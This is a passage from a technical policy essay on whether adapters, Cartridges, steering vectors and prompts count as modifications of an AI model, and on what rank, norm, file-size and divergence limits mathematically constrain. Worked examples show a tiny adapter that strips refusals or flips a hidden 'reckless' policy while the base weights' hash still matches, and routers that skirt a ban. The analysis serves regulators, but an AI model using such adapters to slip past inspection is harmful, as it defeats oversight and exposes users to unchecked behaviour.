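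The result also requires that the feedforward network begin with an ordinary weight matrix and that $a$ not be zero. Real transformers have skip connections, which carry the output of attention around the feedforward network, so they need a second patch that adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, as a steering vector does. In a model with many layers, the updates have to be calculated one layer at a time. Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit because the model doesn't perform them when it reads a prompt, but its output is the same as if it had. The researchers checked the mathematics on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two ways of computing the output agreed to about one part in a million.

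Later work brought the theorem closer to real models. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) corrected the original treatment of skip connections, which did not match standard transformers, and extended the result to every token position and layer. Their result still covered only one step of text generation, and they tested it on linear regression. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) covered the designs behind Gemma, Llama and mixture-of-experts models, many of which lack the constant terms that the original proof needed. In tests on a Gemma 3 model, they removed the prompt and recomputed the patches for every new token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the prompted one every time. With 16-bit arithmetic, the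 two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable formula raised this to 100%.

Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds only for one particular history of tokens and does not show that a transformer actually runs a learning algorithm when it reads. The theorem also applies to any piece of context, including the question the user has just typed, and it holds even for a model with random, untrained weights. If it made a system prompt a modification, it would make every word from the user one too. The theorem does refute the idea that a weight change can produce effects at a given step that context never could, or the reverse, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which changes count as modifications.

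In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried a practical version of the idea that is harder to dismiss. They looked for one fixed weight change that approximates a prompt's effect for all tokens. They ran a small Gemma 3 model on examples with and without an instruction, then used least squares to find the weight change that best reproduced the instruction's effect.

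| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the fixed patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Recalling 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The patches for invented facts also worked much less well when the question was formatted differently from the examples. So the conversion is approximate and sometimes poor. Still, a provider can turn an instruction that was plainly a prompt into an edit of the weights without gradient training and, for simple tasks, without losing accuracy.

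### Cartridges

Cartridges, a method among Engram's technical foundations, are almost exactly halfway between prompts and adapters. When a model reads a document, an ordinary attention cache, or key-value cache, stores a key vector and a value vector for every token in each layer. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant places in the document and the values to get information from them, so the model needs only the cache to answer questions about the document.

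The cache for a long document takes up a lot of memory, so Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained a much smaller one directly. They first had the model generate conversations about parts of the document. They then adjusted the vectors in the small cache by gradient descent until the model's predictions for those conversations, using only that cache, were close to its predictions with the text in its context.

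On long-document benchmarks, the trained caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average. The generated conversations were essential, because a cache trained only to predict the document's next token memorized it perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a later paper on large document collections, gives a compression range of 10 to 100 times.

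A Cartridge goes in the same place as an ordinary cache, and existing server software can load it the same way, so the server handles it like a document the model has already read. It also comes from gradient training on a particular customer's data, and Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it as a kind of adapter. They tried storing the same documents in LoRA adapters instead, which worked less well.

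The principle of equal treatment is hard to apply here. A LoRA adapter computes nearly the same function as a set of merged weights, which suggests that it is a modification. But an adapter trained on a customer's handbook can also do roughly what a Cartridge does, and a Cartridge does roughly what the handbook does when somebody pastes it into the prompt. A lawyer could use these three comparisons to argue that pasting text into a prompt modifies the model, or that merging an adapter into the weights does not. The comparisons are not equally strong, because merging is an algebraic identity apart from rounding errors, while a Cartridge only approximates its document. But similarity of function alone doesn't determine where to draw the line.

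### Four places to draw the line

A regulator who wants to cover adapters but not prompts needs another way to distinguish them. Four candidates are whether the change persists between conversations, whether gradient training produced it, whether a person can read it, and how much information it can hold. The table compares nine cases on these criteria, with rough sizes for the 70-billion-parameter assistant.

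| Case | Base file changes? | Persists? | Made by gradient training? | Readable? | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Yes | No | Yes | 6 kilobytes (1,000 words) |
| Saved text memory | No | Yes | No | Yes | 90 kilobytes (50 texts of 300 words) |
| Soft prompt | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1.6 megabytes (100 vectors) |
| Trained key-value cache (Cartridge) | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2.2 gigabytes (128,000 tokens of documents) |
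| Steering vector | No | Yes, while switched on | Often not | No | 16 kilobytes (one layer) |
| Separate adapter | No | Yes | Yes | No | 42 megabytes |
| Merged adapter | Yes, in the served copy | Yes | Yes | No | 140 gigabytes |
| Stored full difference | No | Yes | Yes | No | 140 gigabytes |
| Router choosing among fixed adapters | No | Only if it saves its choice | Not after release | The choice, but not the adapters | 10 bits per user (1,024 adapters) |

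(The Cartridge figure assumes that the average saving of 38.6 times also holds for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Eyuboglu and colleagues say needs 84 gigabytes for a context of that length.)

Persistence is the least useful criterion because nearly everything in the table persists, except what a user types in a single conversation. It is more useful if the rule also distinguishes changes made by a person from those accumulated by software. A system prompt stays the same until a person edits it, whereas software keeps adding to saved memories and nightly adapters. This distinction is closer to the purpose of a ban on self-modification, but it still puts text memories and adapters in the same category.

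Whether a file was produced by gradient training is a better test. It groups soft prompts and Cartridges with adapters, which seems right because the same kind of optimization produced all three. A test based on "learning" would be too broad, because *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that learning from examples in a prompt is learning in the mathematical sense, even though the model doesn't explicitly encode what it observes. But the gradient-training test depends on a file's history, which an inspector usually can't determine from the file. It also misses the patches that Mazzawi and colleagues calculated by least squares, which do change weights. A ban that covered only gradient training would give providers a good reason to improve such methods.

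A router offers another way around the ban. Suppose the provider trains 1,024 adapters before release and never changes them. Choosing one for each user records only ten bits about that user. But a router can also blend adapters, and a fixed blend is itself an adapter. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which is about image models, constructs it by stacking the $A$ matrices on top of each other, putting the $B$ matrices side by side, and multiplying each $B$ by its share of the blend. Sixteen rank-8 adapters become one adapter of rank up to 128. Software could adjust each user's sixteen shares every night by trial and error, in effect giving that user a new adapter without further gradient training or a new adapter file.

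A size limit would not separate adapters from prompts, though it could be useful for other reasons. The Cartridge in the table is about 50 times as large as the adapter but changes no weights, and the steering vector is smaller than the text memory.

Readability is probably the best of the four. It separates the system prompt and the text memory from every trained module, and it clearly fits the purpose of a ban, because unsupervised changes are worrying partly because nobody can check them. A user can find a false note in a list of saved notes and delete it, and a provider can search ten million such lists for dangerous instructions, but neither can do that with 21 million numbers. Readable text can still have effects that no reader would predict. An assistant that writes notes for itself could also drift into a shorthand that only it can use, so a rule would have to require that the notes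 stay intelligible to people.

The best definition of a modification is probably a persistent change that software makes after release and that a person cannot read. This covers soft prompts, Cartridges, steering vectors and adapters (separate or merged) if software creates or updates them after release. It excludes ordinary prompts and text memories. Routers need their own clause because the adapters stay fixed and only each adapter's share changes. The definition would not reflect how much each method changes the assistant. It treats text differently because people can supervise text more easily.

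### The shared base or the system one user meets

All of this assumes that a change to the assistant is a change to "the model". In the table, only the merged adapter changes the base file. The provider in the example makes 3.65 billion modifications in a year if "the model" means the system that one user interacts with, but none if it means the shared base.

Salvaggio (2026) raises the same problem for AI research in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. For adapters, there are at least three answers. The self could be the base weights, which never change. It could be the combination of the base weights with one user's adapter and memories, which changes every night, although the training software that changes it is outside it. Or it could include the training software too, and only then does the system clearly modify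 itself. If a legislator widens the definition just far enough to include the adapter, the ban may still not apply, because the training software that made the change is not part of the self under that definition.

The choice also determines what a safety test has to cover. Every user in the example has an adapter, so nobody uses the base model alone. If a regulator tests only the base model, the results apply to the assistants people use only to the extent that the adapters don't change the tested behavior.

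The definition of "the model" also affects who is responsible. Suppose one company publishes an open model and a startup trains adapters on it for law firms. If the model is the base, the startup has modified nothing, and the publisher does not know what the adapters do. If the model is the system that a law firm uses, the startup modifies it and is the natural party to test it and keep records.

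The narrow definition is still useful because the base is easy to inspect and a change to it can reach every user at once. A law could keep a strict rule for the base file and add a second rule, based on the wider definition, for the rest of the system. The provider would then have to account for its adapters even if the base file never changed.

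## What rank and size limit mathematically

A legislator who accepts that an adapter modifies the model may still want to exempt small adapters by capping rank or file size, which an inspector can check from the file alone. A cap would work if small adapters could change behavior only a little, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from rank or size about how far an adapter can move the model from its base. Most of the mathematics on adapters instead concerns how well a small adapter can copy some larger change.

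### What a rank limit rules out

Some of the $r(m+n)$ trained numbers in a rank-$r$ correction to an $m$ by $n$ matrix are redundant. In a rank-1 adapter, doubling $b$ and halving $a$ leaves $b(a \cdot x)$ the same. More generally, multiplying $B$ by any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged, which removes $r^2$ choices. The correction therefore has

$$r(m + n - r)$$

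degrees of freedom, meaning independent numbers that specify it. For one 8192 by 8192 matrix in the assistant with ten million users, rank 8 gives 131,008 degrees of freedom, compared with 67 million for an unrestricted change.

This restricts what the adapter can do inside a layer. The correction ignores any part of the input that is perpendicular to all eight rows of $A$, and it can only add combinations of the eight columns of $B$. Later layers process the result nonlinearly, so the restriction soon disappears. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compared the internal state of Google's Gemma-2-9B with and without adapters of rank 4 to 32, and found that the difference varied along all 3,584 dimensions.

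The classic result on low-rank copies is the Eckart–Young theorem. Any matrix $M$ is a sum of rank-1 pieces,

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, as are the $v_i$, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the strength of each piece. The best rank-$r$ copy of $M$ keeps the $r$ strongest pieces and drops the rest. If full fine-tuning produced an update with singular values 10, 4, 1 and 0.5, the best rank-2 copy would lose about 1% of its squared size. If the update had 8192 equal singular values, the best rank-8 copy would lose 99.9%.

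LoRA training can reach this optimum, at least in an idealized form. Rushka and Klabjan (2026) proved in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* that when the task is to approximate a given matrix, training with infinitely small steps from a suitable starting point converges to the Eckart–Young copy. Arunan J (2026) studied a simplified setting in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, where the loss grows with the squared distance from the ideal update. In that setting, if the rank is too low for the task, the dropped singular values set a minimum error that more training data cannot reduce. A rank limit therefore keeps an adapter from copying a change that is spread evenly over thousands of directions.

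Many tasks don't need a change like that. A low-rank update can differ greatly from the full update and still work equally well. Rushka and Klabjan also studied a loss that depends only on the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Full training and LoRA of any rank both bring this loss to zero, but they produce very different matrices. By their formula, for a 4096 by 4096 matrix and rank 8, the typical distance between the two solutions is about 23 times the size of the full-training solution.

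A limit on rank may also do no harm when there is little training data, because an update affects training only through its effect on the inputs in that data. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if training also penalizes the size of the update, then for three of the attention matrices some optimal update has a rank no higher than the number of independent input vectors. If the training text were eight tokens long, rank 8 would be enough to match the best unrestricted update of those matrices. For the assistant's 10,000 tokens a night, the bound adds no information, since an 8192 by 8192 matrix can't have a rank above 8192 anyway.

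### Matching another model exactly

The most ambitious thing one could ask of an adapter is to turn the base into some other model altogether. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out a rank at which this is always possible. For plain networks without attention, under mild conditions, suitable adapters exist if

$$\text{rank} \ge \text{width of the base} \times \frac{\text{depth of the target}}{\text{depth of the base}}$$

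The base can even have random weights. The construction also adjusts the constants that each layer adds.

Depth helps because corrections in successive layers combine. In a purely linear network, rank-8 corrections in 80 layers can act together like a single correction of rank 640, so the whole change can have a much higher rank than the limit on each matrix. To imitate an arbitrary 8-layer network, an 80-layer base of width 8192 needs adapters of rank 820, which hold about twice as many numbers as the network they imitate. That is reasonable, since the adapters have to supply everything useful when the base is random.

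Zeng and Lee prove that adapters can make a base transformer match any target transformer of the same size if their rank is at least half the length of the internal vectors, or 4096 for vectors of 8192 entries. The assistant's adapters have rank 8, which is 512 times lower. The theorem doesn't show that these adapters are safely limited, for two reasons. First, a target closer to the base needs a lower rank. If the base and target differ by a rank of at most 16 at every step that the proof has to match, rank 8 is enough. Second, the proof leaves out the skip connections of real transformers.

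The theorem doesn't help a provider much either, because it only shows that suitable adapters exist. Ordinary training might never find them.

### Error bounds for attention

Newer results cover ranks below the threshold and take the task into account. In *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, Conangla Planes (2026) considers one attention head, which sets how much weight the current token gives to each earlier token. These weights are probabilities that add up to 1. Conangla Planes studies how closely a rank-$r$ update to the head's query matrix can reproduce a desired attention pattern produced by a large update, on inputs from a given task.

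The singular values of the large update don't answer this by themselves. Its strongest piece might respond to a direction that the task's inputs never contain, and dropping that piece costs nothing. Conangla Planes therefore weights the update by how the task uses each direction and takes the singular values $\sigma_j$ of the weighted matrix. The part that a rank-$r$ copy must drop is

$$T_r = \sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2$$

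The smallest achievable error, measured as a KL divergence (a gap between two probability distributions, where 0 means they are identical), is then at most

$$\min\left\{\frac{T_r}{4},\ \sqrt{2T_r}\right\}$$

With $T_r = 0.04$, for example, some rank-$r$ update has an error of at most 0.01. Under further assumptions, the error also has a lower bound of the same form, so a rank can be provably too low. In one sample calculation by Conangla Planes, the two bounds differ by a factor of up to 20,000.

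These bounds apply only to the attention pattern. They don't limit the head's output or the final loss, because later parts of the model can amplify, shrink or cancel an attention error.

Magnitude can also make up for missing rank. Attention turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Once one score is far above the others, raising it further barely changes the probabilities. Conangla Planes constructed a family of attention patterns in which matching nine contexts with finite scores requires rank 9. If the scores can grow without limit, rank 6 gets arbitrarily close to the same limiting pattern. A regulator who capped only the rank would not prevent an adapter from compensating with larger scores.

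A more basic problem for a ban is that all of these theorems measure the gap between an adapter and some target. An adapter that approximates a target poorly can still move the model very far from the base.

### A rank-one update of any size

A tiny model is enough to show this. It takes an input of two numbers and produces two scores, the first for refusing a request and the second for complying. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The frozen weights and a rank-one correction are

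$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ t \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ t & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the input $(2, 0)$ stand for a dangerous request and $(0, 2)$ for a harmless one. The base gives the dangerous request scores of 2 and 0, so it refuses with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. With the correction, the scores are 2 and $2t$.

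| $t$ | Rank of the correction | Refusals of the dangerous request | Refusals of the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0000015% | 12% |

The rank is 1 for every nonzero $t$, while the refusals almost disappear. The file size doesn't change either, because storing 10 takes no more space than storing 1. The same is true of a larger matrix, since multiplying $b$ by a thousand makes the correction a thousand times as strong without adding any numbers.

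The last column shows the restriction that rank does impose. The correction responds only to the first entry of the input, so the harmless request gets the same answer as before for every $t$. An inspector who tested only harmless requests would therefore find no difference. Low rank can concentrate a change on inputs that a general test is likely to miss.

### Two policies and one switch

In a toy model, the adapter has to supply the bad behavior itself. In a large model the base may already contain it. Imagine a base that learned to imitate many kinds of writers and can answer either as a careful assistant or as a reckless one. One direction $s$ in its internal state $h$ chooses between them:

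$$p(\text{reply}) = g(s \cdot h)\, p_{\text{careful}}(\text{reply}) + \big(1 - g(s \cdot h)\big)\, p_{\text{reckless}}(\text{reply})$$

Here $g$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases. The developers trained the model so that $s \cdot h$ is normally about 5, which means the careful policy produces the answer 99.3% of the time.

Adding a rank-one adapter with $b = -10s$ and a row $a$ that matches nearly every input with a strength of about 1 lowers $s \cdot h$ from 5 to −5, and the reckless policy then answers 99.3% of the time. For vectors of 8192 entries, the adapter has 16,384 numbers, which take up 33 kilobytes. None of them encode how to be reckless, because that knowledge is all in the frozen weights, whose hash still matches.

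Real models may contain nothing this neat, and experiments would have to show how close they come. If the developers had completely removed the reckless policy from the base, the same adapter would have nothing to switch on. The two cases differ only in the base, so an inspector who had only the 33-kilobyte adapter file couldn't tell whether it was harmless or replaced the assistant's whole policy. Any guarantee based on the adapter's size has to hold for both bases, so it can't be useful.

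### Limits on the norm

The toy example suggests limiting $t$. For a general matrix, the corresponding quantity is the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, also called the spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. For every input $x$,

$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert \le \sigma_1(\Delta W)\, \lVert x \rVert$$

In the toy model, $\sigma_1$ equals $t$ for positive $t$. If $\sigma_1$ is 0.1 and the input has length 10, the adapter changes the layer's output by at most 1. This guarantee covers one layer, and a regulator could enforce it. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes an adapter built so that training can't push any singular value above a set limit. An inspector can also compute $\sigma_1$ from the finished file.

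The trouble starts when the shift passes through the rest of the model. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, $x + \text{block}(x)$. Even if a block never amplifies differences between its inputs, the sum can double them, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out. With 40 layers and a factor of 2 for each, the worst case is

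$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

A shift of 0.001 in the first layer could then grow to about a billion at the output. To guarantee a final shift of at most 1, the regulator would have to keep the first shift below about $10^{-12}$, which is far less than the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic, so no useful adapter would pass. The assistant in the example has 80 layers, which makes the factor about $10^{24}$. Standard attention has no global limit of this kind.

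One could instead redesign the base so that the guaranteed limit is small enough to be useful. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with limits on every weight matrix. With a total growth factor below 10, their 145-million-parameter model predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required loosening the limits until the guaranteed factor was $10^{264}$. Yet the largest internal value they saw in this loosened model, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160, far below the worst case.

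Measurements on adapters also show much slower growth. In Prasanth K's experiment, the average shift in the internal state grew 15- to 18-fold between layers 5 and 38, even though the adapters also corrected attention matrices in between, adding to the shift. Doubling at each of those 33 layers would have multiplied it by more than eight billion. Rank had little effect on the size of the shift. At layer 38 it was 321 for the rank-4 adapter and 331 for the rank-32 adapter, which had eight times as many trained parameters.

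A more realistic rule might therefore use relative changes. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) proposes measuring the distance between two networks by a product over the relative change in each layer. If changes compound this way, altering each of 40 layers by 1% gives $1.01^{40} - 1$, or about 49%. This is a sensible reason for caution about small changes in deep networks, but the measure is still far too loose to certify an adapter as harmless.

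For typical inputs, a measured factor, such as 18, can probably replace the worst-case one. But the measured factor is an average over ordinary text, so we can infer little from it about the one direction where a small push has a large effect. The switch between two policies is such a direction. If $g$ is steep enough, even an adapter with a tiny norm can flip the switch.

### Limits on bits

A file of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ forms, so a regulator who caps the file size also caps the number of possible adapters. For the assistant's 21 million numbers at 16 bits each, that number is about $2^{336{,}000{,}000}$, so the cap isn't much of a constraint. Limits on rank and norm still leave a huge number. Arunan J uses the fact that the number of clearly different rank-$r$ matrices within a fixed norm grows exponentially with $r$ times the width.

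Even a very small cap on adapter size doesn't limit behavior. One bit allows only two possible adapters, but if the loading software already stores the direction that switches the behavior, one adapter can leave the assistant unchanged while the other makes it reckless.

The number of bits in an adapter limits how much information it can store. Nobody can reliably recover a thousand random coin flips from a 500-bit file. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much of this capacity an adapter can use. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so each sequence contained exactly 704 bits that no model could guess. If the adapted model could encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter had stored the other 504.

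On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Storage per parameter also depended on which matrices the adapter modified. Of two adapters with about 37,000 trained parameters each, the one on the feedforward matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention matrices stored 2.03. On Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, the corresponding figures were 2.27 and 0.53.

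The assistant's adapters correct only attention matrices. If the two attention figures carried over to its 70-billion-parameter base, each adapter could hold roughly 11 to 43 million bits. A year of one user's nightly training data is 3.65 million tokens, or about 15 million bits at an assumed 4 bits a token (ordinary text is much easier to predict than random tokens). A 42-megabyte adapter, though tiny compared with the base, might therefore have room for most of a year's conversations, which matters for privacy.

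How much an adapter can store is a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behavior, though. Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a model with random weights. Once they let training adjust the scale of the model's outputs, most of these adapters stored 2 to 7% more per number than adapters on the pretrained model. So an adapter's capacity for random data barely depends on what the base model has learned, while its ability to switch policies depends almost entirely on it. The choice of which numbers to train also affects behavior. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training randomly chosen parts of an adapter left the model's output probabilities close to those of the base, whereas training selected parts led to new solutions.

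A limit on bits has one more use, which is to guard against lucky results on training data. The classic argument, which *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) builds on, is that a small set of possible adapters offers few chances for one to look good by accident. For an error rate between 0 and 1 and $N$ independent examples, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

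$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With an 8,000-bit adapter, a million examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.05. With the assistant's 336 million bits and 10,000 examples, it is more than 100, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even the smaller value only means that the adapter will do on similar data what it did in training. If it learned to stop refusing dangerous requests, it will probably also comply with similar new ones.

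### Limits on the output

The remaining option is to measure the model's answers directly. Let $P$ be the adapted model's probabilities for every possible reply $y$ to one prompt, and $Q$ the base model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D(P \Vert Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

in units called nats. It is zero if the two models respond identically and grows as the adapted model favors replies that the base considers unlikely. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a statement about events. For any set $E$ of replies, such as all those that contain working malware,

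$$|P(E) - Q(E)| \le \sqrt{\frac{D(P \Vert Q)}{2}}$$

If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points, whatever the adapter's rank, size or norm. The inequality is nearly exact in some cases. For example, if the base model outputs "yes" half the time and the adapted model does so 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.0201 nats.

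This is the first limit that constrains behavior, but ten percentage points can be a lot for a rare event. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows the probability of a bad reply to rise from 0.1% to about 1.2%. That may be tolerable for one user, but if ten million users each send one prompt with this risk, the expected number of bad replies could rise from 10,000 to about 120,000.

The guarantee also holds only for the prompt in question. In the toy model with $t = 3$, the divergence is zero on the harmless request and about 2 nats on the dangerous one. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, the average divergence is 0.02 nats, the same as before, even though refusals of dangerous requests have dropped from 88% to 1.8%. A regulator would need a limit for each prompt, and nobody can test every prompt in advance.

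A per-token limit on divergence also becomes weaker as replies get longer. The divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens, so 0.02 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 500 tokens. At 10 nats, Pinsker's inequality only limits the change in any probability to a value above 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1. Keeping a 500-token reply within 0.02 nats requires an average of at most 0.00004 nats per token.

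Most personal adapters would fail such a test for harmless reasons. An adapter that makes the assistant end every email with "Cheers" instead of "Best regards" may cause a large divergence on those words, because the formula treats a change of tone the same as a change in what the assistant is willing to do. A strict limit makes more sense for prompts where the answer shouldn't depend on the user, such as requests for help with a crime.

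Frozen base weights offer one way to handle untested prompts. Since the base is already in memory, the server could run it alongside the adapted model and keep a running total of the divergence between them at each token. Before the total passed 0.02 nats, the server would switch to the base for the rest of the reply. Pinsker's limit would then apply to every prompt people send, though the computation would roughly double. But an adapter that had learned how someone writes would probably reach 0.02 nats within a few words, and the user would get the rest of the reply from the base.

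## How much skill and knowledge a small adapter can add

In theory, a small adapter can move a model very far from its base, but real ones may not. The measurements seem contradictory at first. Training an adapter of 13 numbers gave one model about two thirds of the gain in math that came from training all 7.6 billion of its weights, but another model still couldn't handle a travel booking properly after training with an adapter of 104 million numbers.

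Most of these results are consistent with each other if we distinguish drawing out an ability the base already has from adding something it lacks. If a model solves a type of problem on one attempt in five, it already has the ability, and training only has to make it reliable. But a model that has never seen a company's price list can't recite it until someone puts the prices into its weights or its prompt. The distinction also matters for enforcement, because a regulator can look for dormant abilities before release by training small adapters on the base, but can't find what a later adapter will add from a customer's data, since it doesn't exist yet.

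### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

The clearest cases of training drawing out abilities the model already has come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the attempts that did better than average. The model has no correct solutions to copy, so training mostly strengthens what it already does at least occasionally.

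Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested how small an adapter can be for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, on grade-school math problems and harder ones from the MATH benchmark. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, trying a range of learning rates for each, and LoRA reached the same peak accuracy even at rank 1. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data already included material that improves its math, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning contributes. In a larger experiment on Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning, and both methods led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

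The small amount of information in the scores helps explain why rank 1 is enough. Each attempt is either right or wrong, so its score carries at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of this Llama model has about 3 million numbers, almost ten times as many. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given text, can provide about one bit per token rather than one per attempt.

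The true figure for reinforcement learning can be much lower than one bit per attempt. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and zero if it never succeeds. With one success in a thousand, all 320,000 attempts together carry only about 3,700 bits. A weak base therefore learns little from this kind of training, and a larger adapter wouldn't help.

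Thinking Machines Lab limits the estimate to policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning it used, because other kinds might extract more information from each attempt. By the same estimate, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million attempts. The company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. One user's adapter in the running example has 21 million numbers, so it could probably hold everything DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned in that training, although the training would take far more computation than a nightly run.

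### Thirteen trained numbers

An ordinary LoRA adapter can't go below rank 1, which still means millions of numbers in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got around this with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a frozen matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\right)V^T$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the weight matrix and hold its strongest singular directions, two of them in the main experiments. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and groups of weight matrices can share the same $v_i$. The base model and the random matrices determine the directions in which the weights can change, and the $v_i$ set how far they change in each direction. Thirteen trained numbers take up 26 bytes.

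Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on difficult math problems and tested them on six math benchmarks.

| Base model | Trained numbers | Average score | Share of full fine-tuning's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 32.7 | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All 3.1 billion | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.3 | |
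| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so differences of a point or two don't mean much. The paper's headline result, 91% on grade-school problems with an adapter of 13 numbers, is harder to interpret because the untrained 7B model scores 76% in one part of the paper and 88.2% in another. The gain is either 15 points or about 3, so the averages over six benchmarks are better evidence.

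Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that the 26-byte adapter only had to change its style, such as by making it write longer solutions. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. All of these experiments were on math, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other fields.

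The training method also matters a great deal at this size. On the grade-school problems, training 13 numbers to imitate written solutions brought the 7B model to 83%, while training them with reinforcement learning brought it to 91%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to supervised training pushing the adapter to store every detail of a written solution, including the many that have nothing to do with being right.

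Supervised training can still draw out ability when it changes very few parameters. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap.

### A larger base with a smaller adapter

Mind Lab compared three Qwen models, all previously trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, after broadly similar amounts of reinforcement learning. *On the Scaling of PEFT* reports each gain as a share of the points the model could still have gained, so a rise from 40% to 52% counts as 20%, or 12 of a possible 60 points.

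| Base model and training | Trained numbers | Gain on competition math (AIME 2025) | Gain on graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, all weights | 1.5 billion | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| 7B, rank-64 adapter | 160 million | 11.3% | 27.2% |
| 32B, rank-8 adapter | 70 million | 20.6% | 33.0% |

The 32B model gained the most, with less than a twentieth as many trained numbers as the 1.5B model. Mind Lab cautions that model size and training method varied together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger base. It also doesn't show that adapters beat full fine-tuning on the same model. This confound matters less for a legal cap on trained numbers, because the 32B adapter was the smallest change in the table by that measure and still produced the largest gains.

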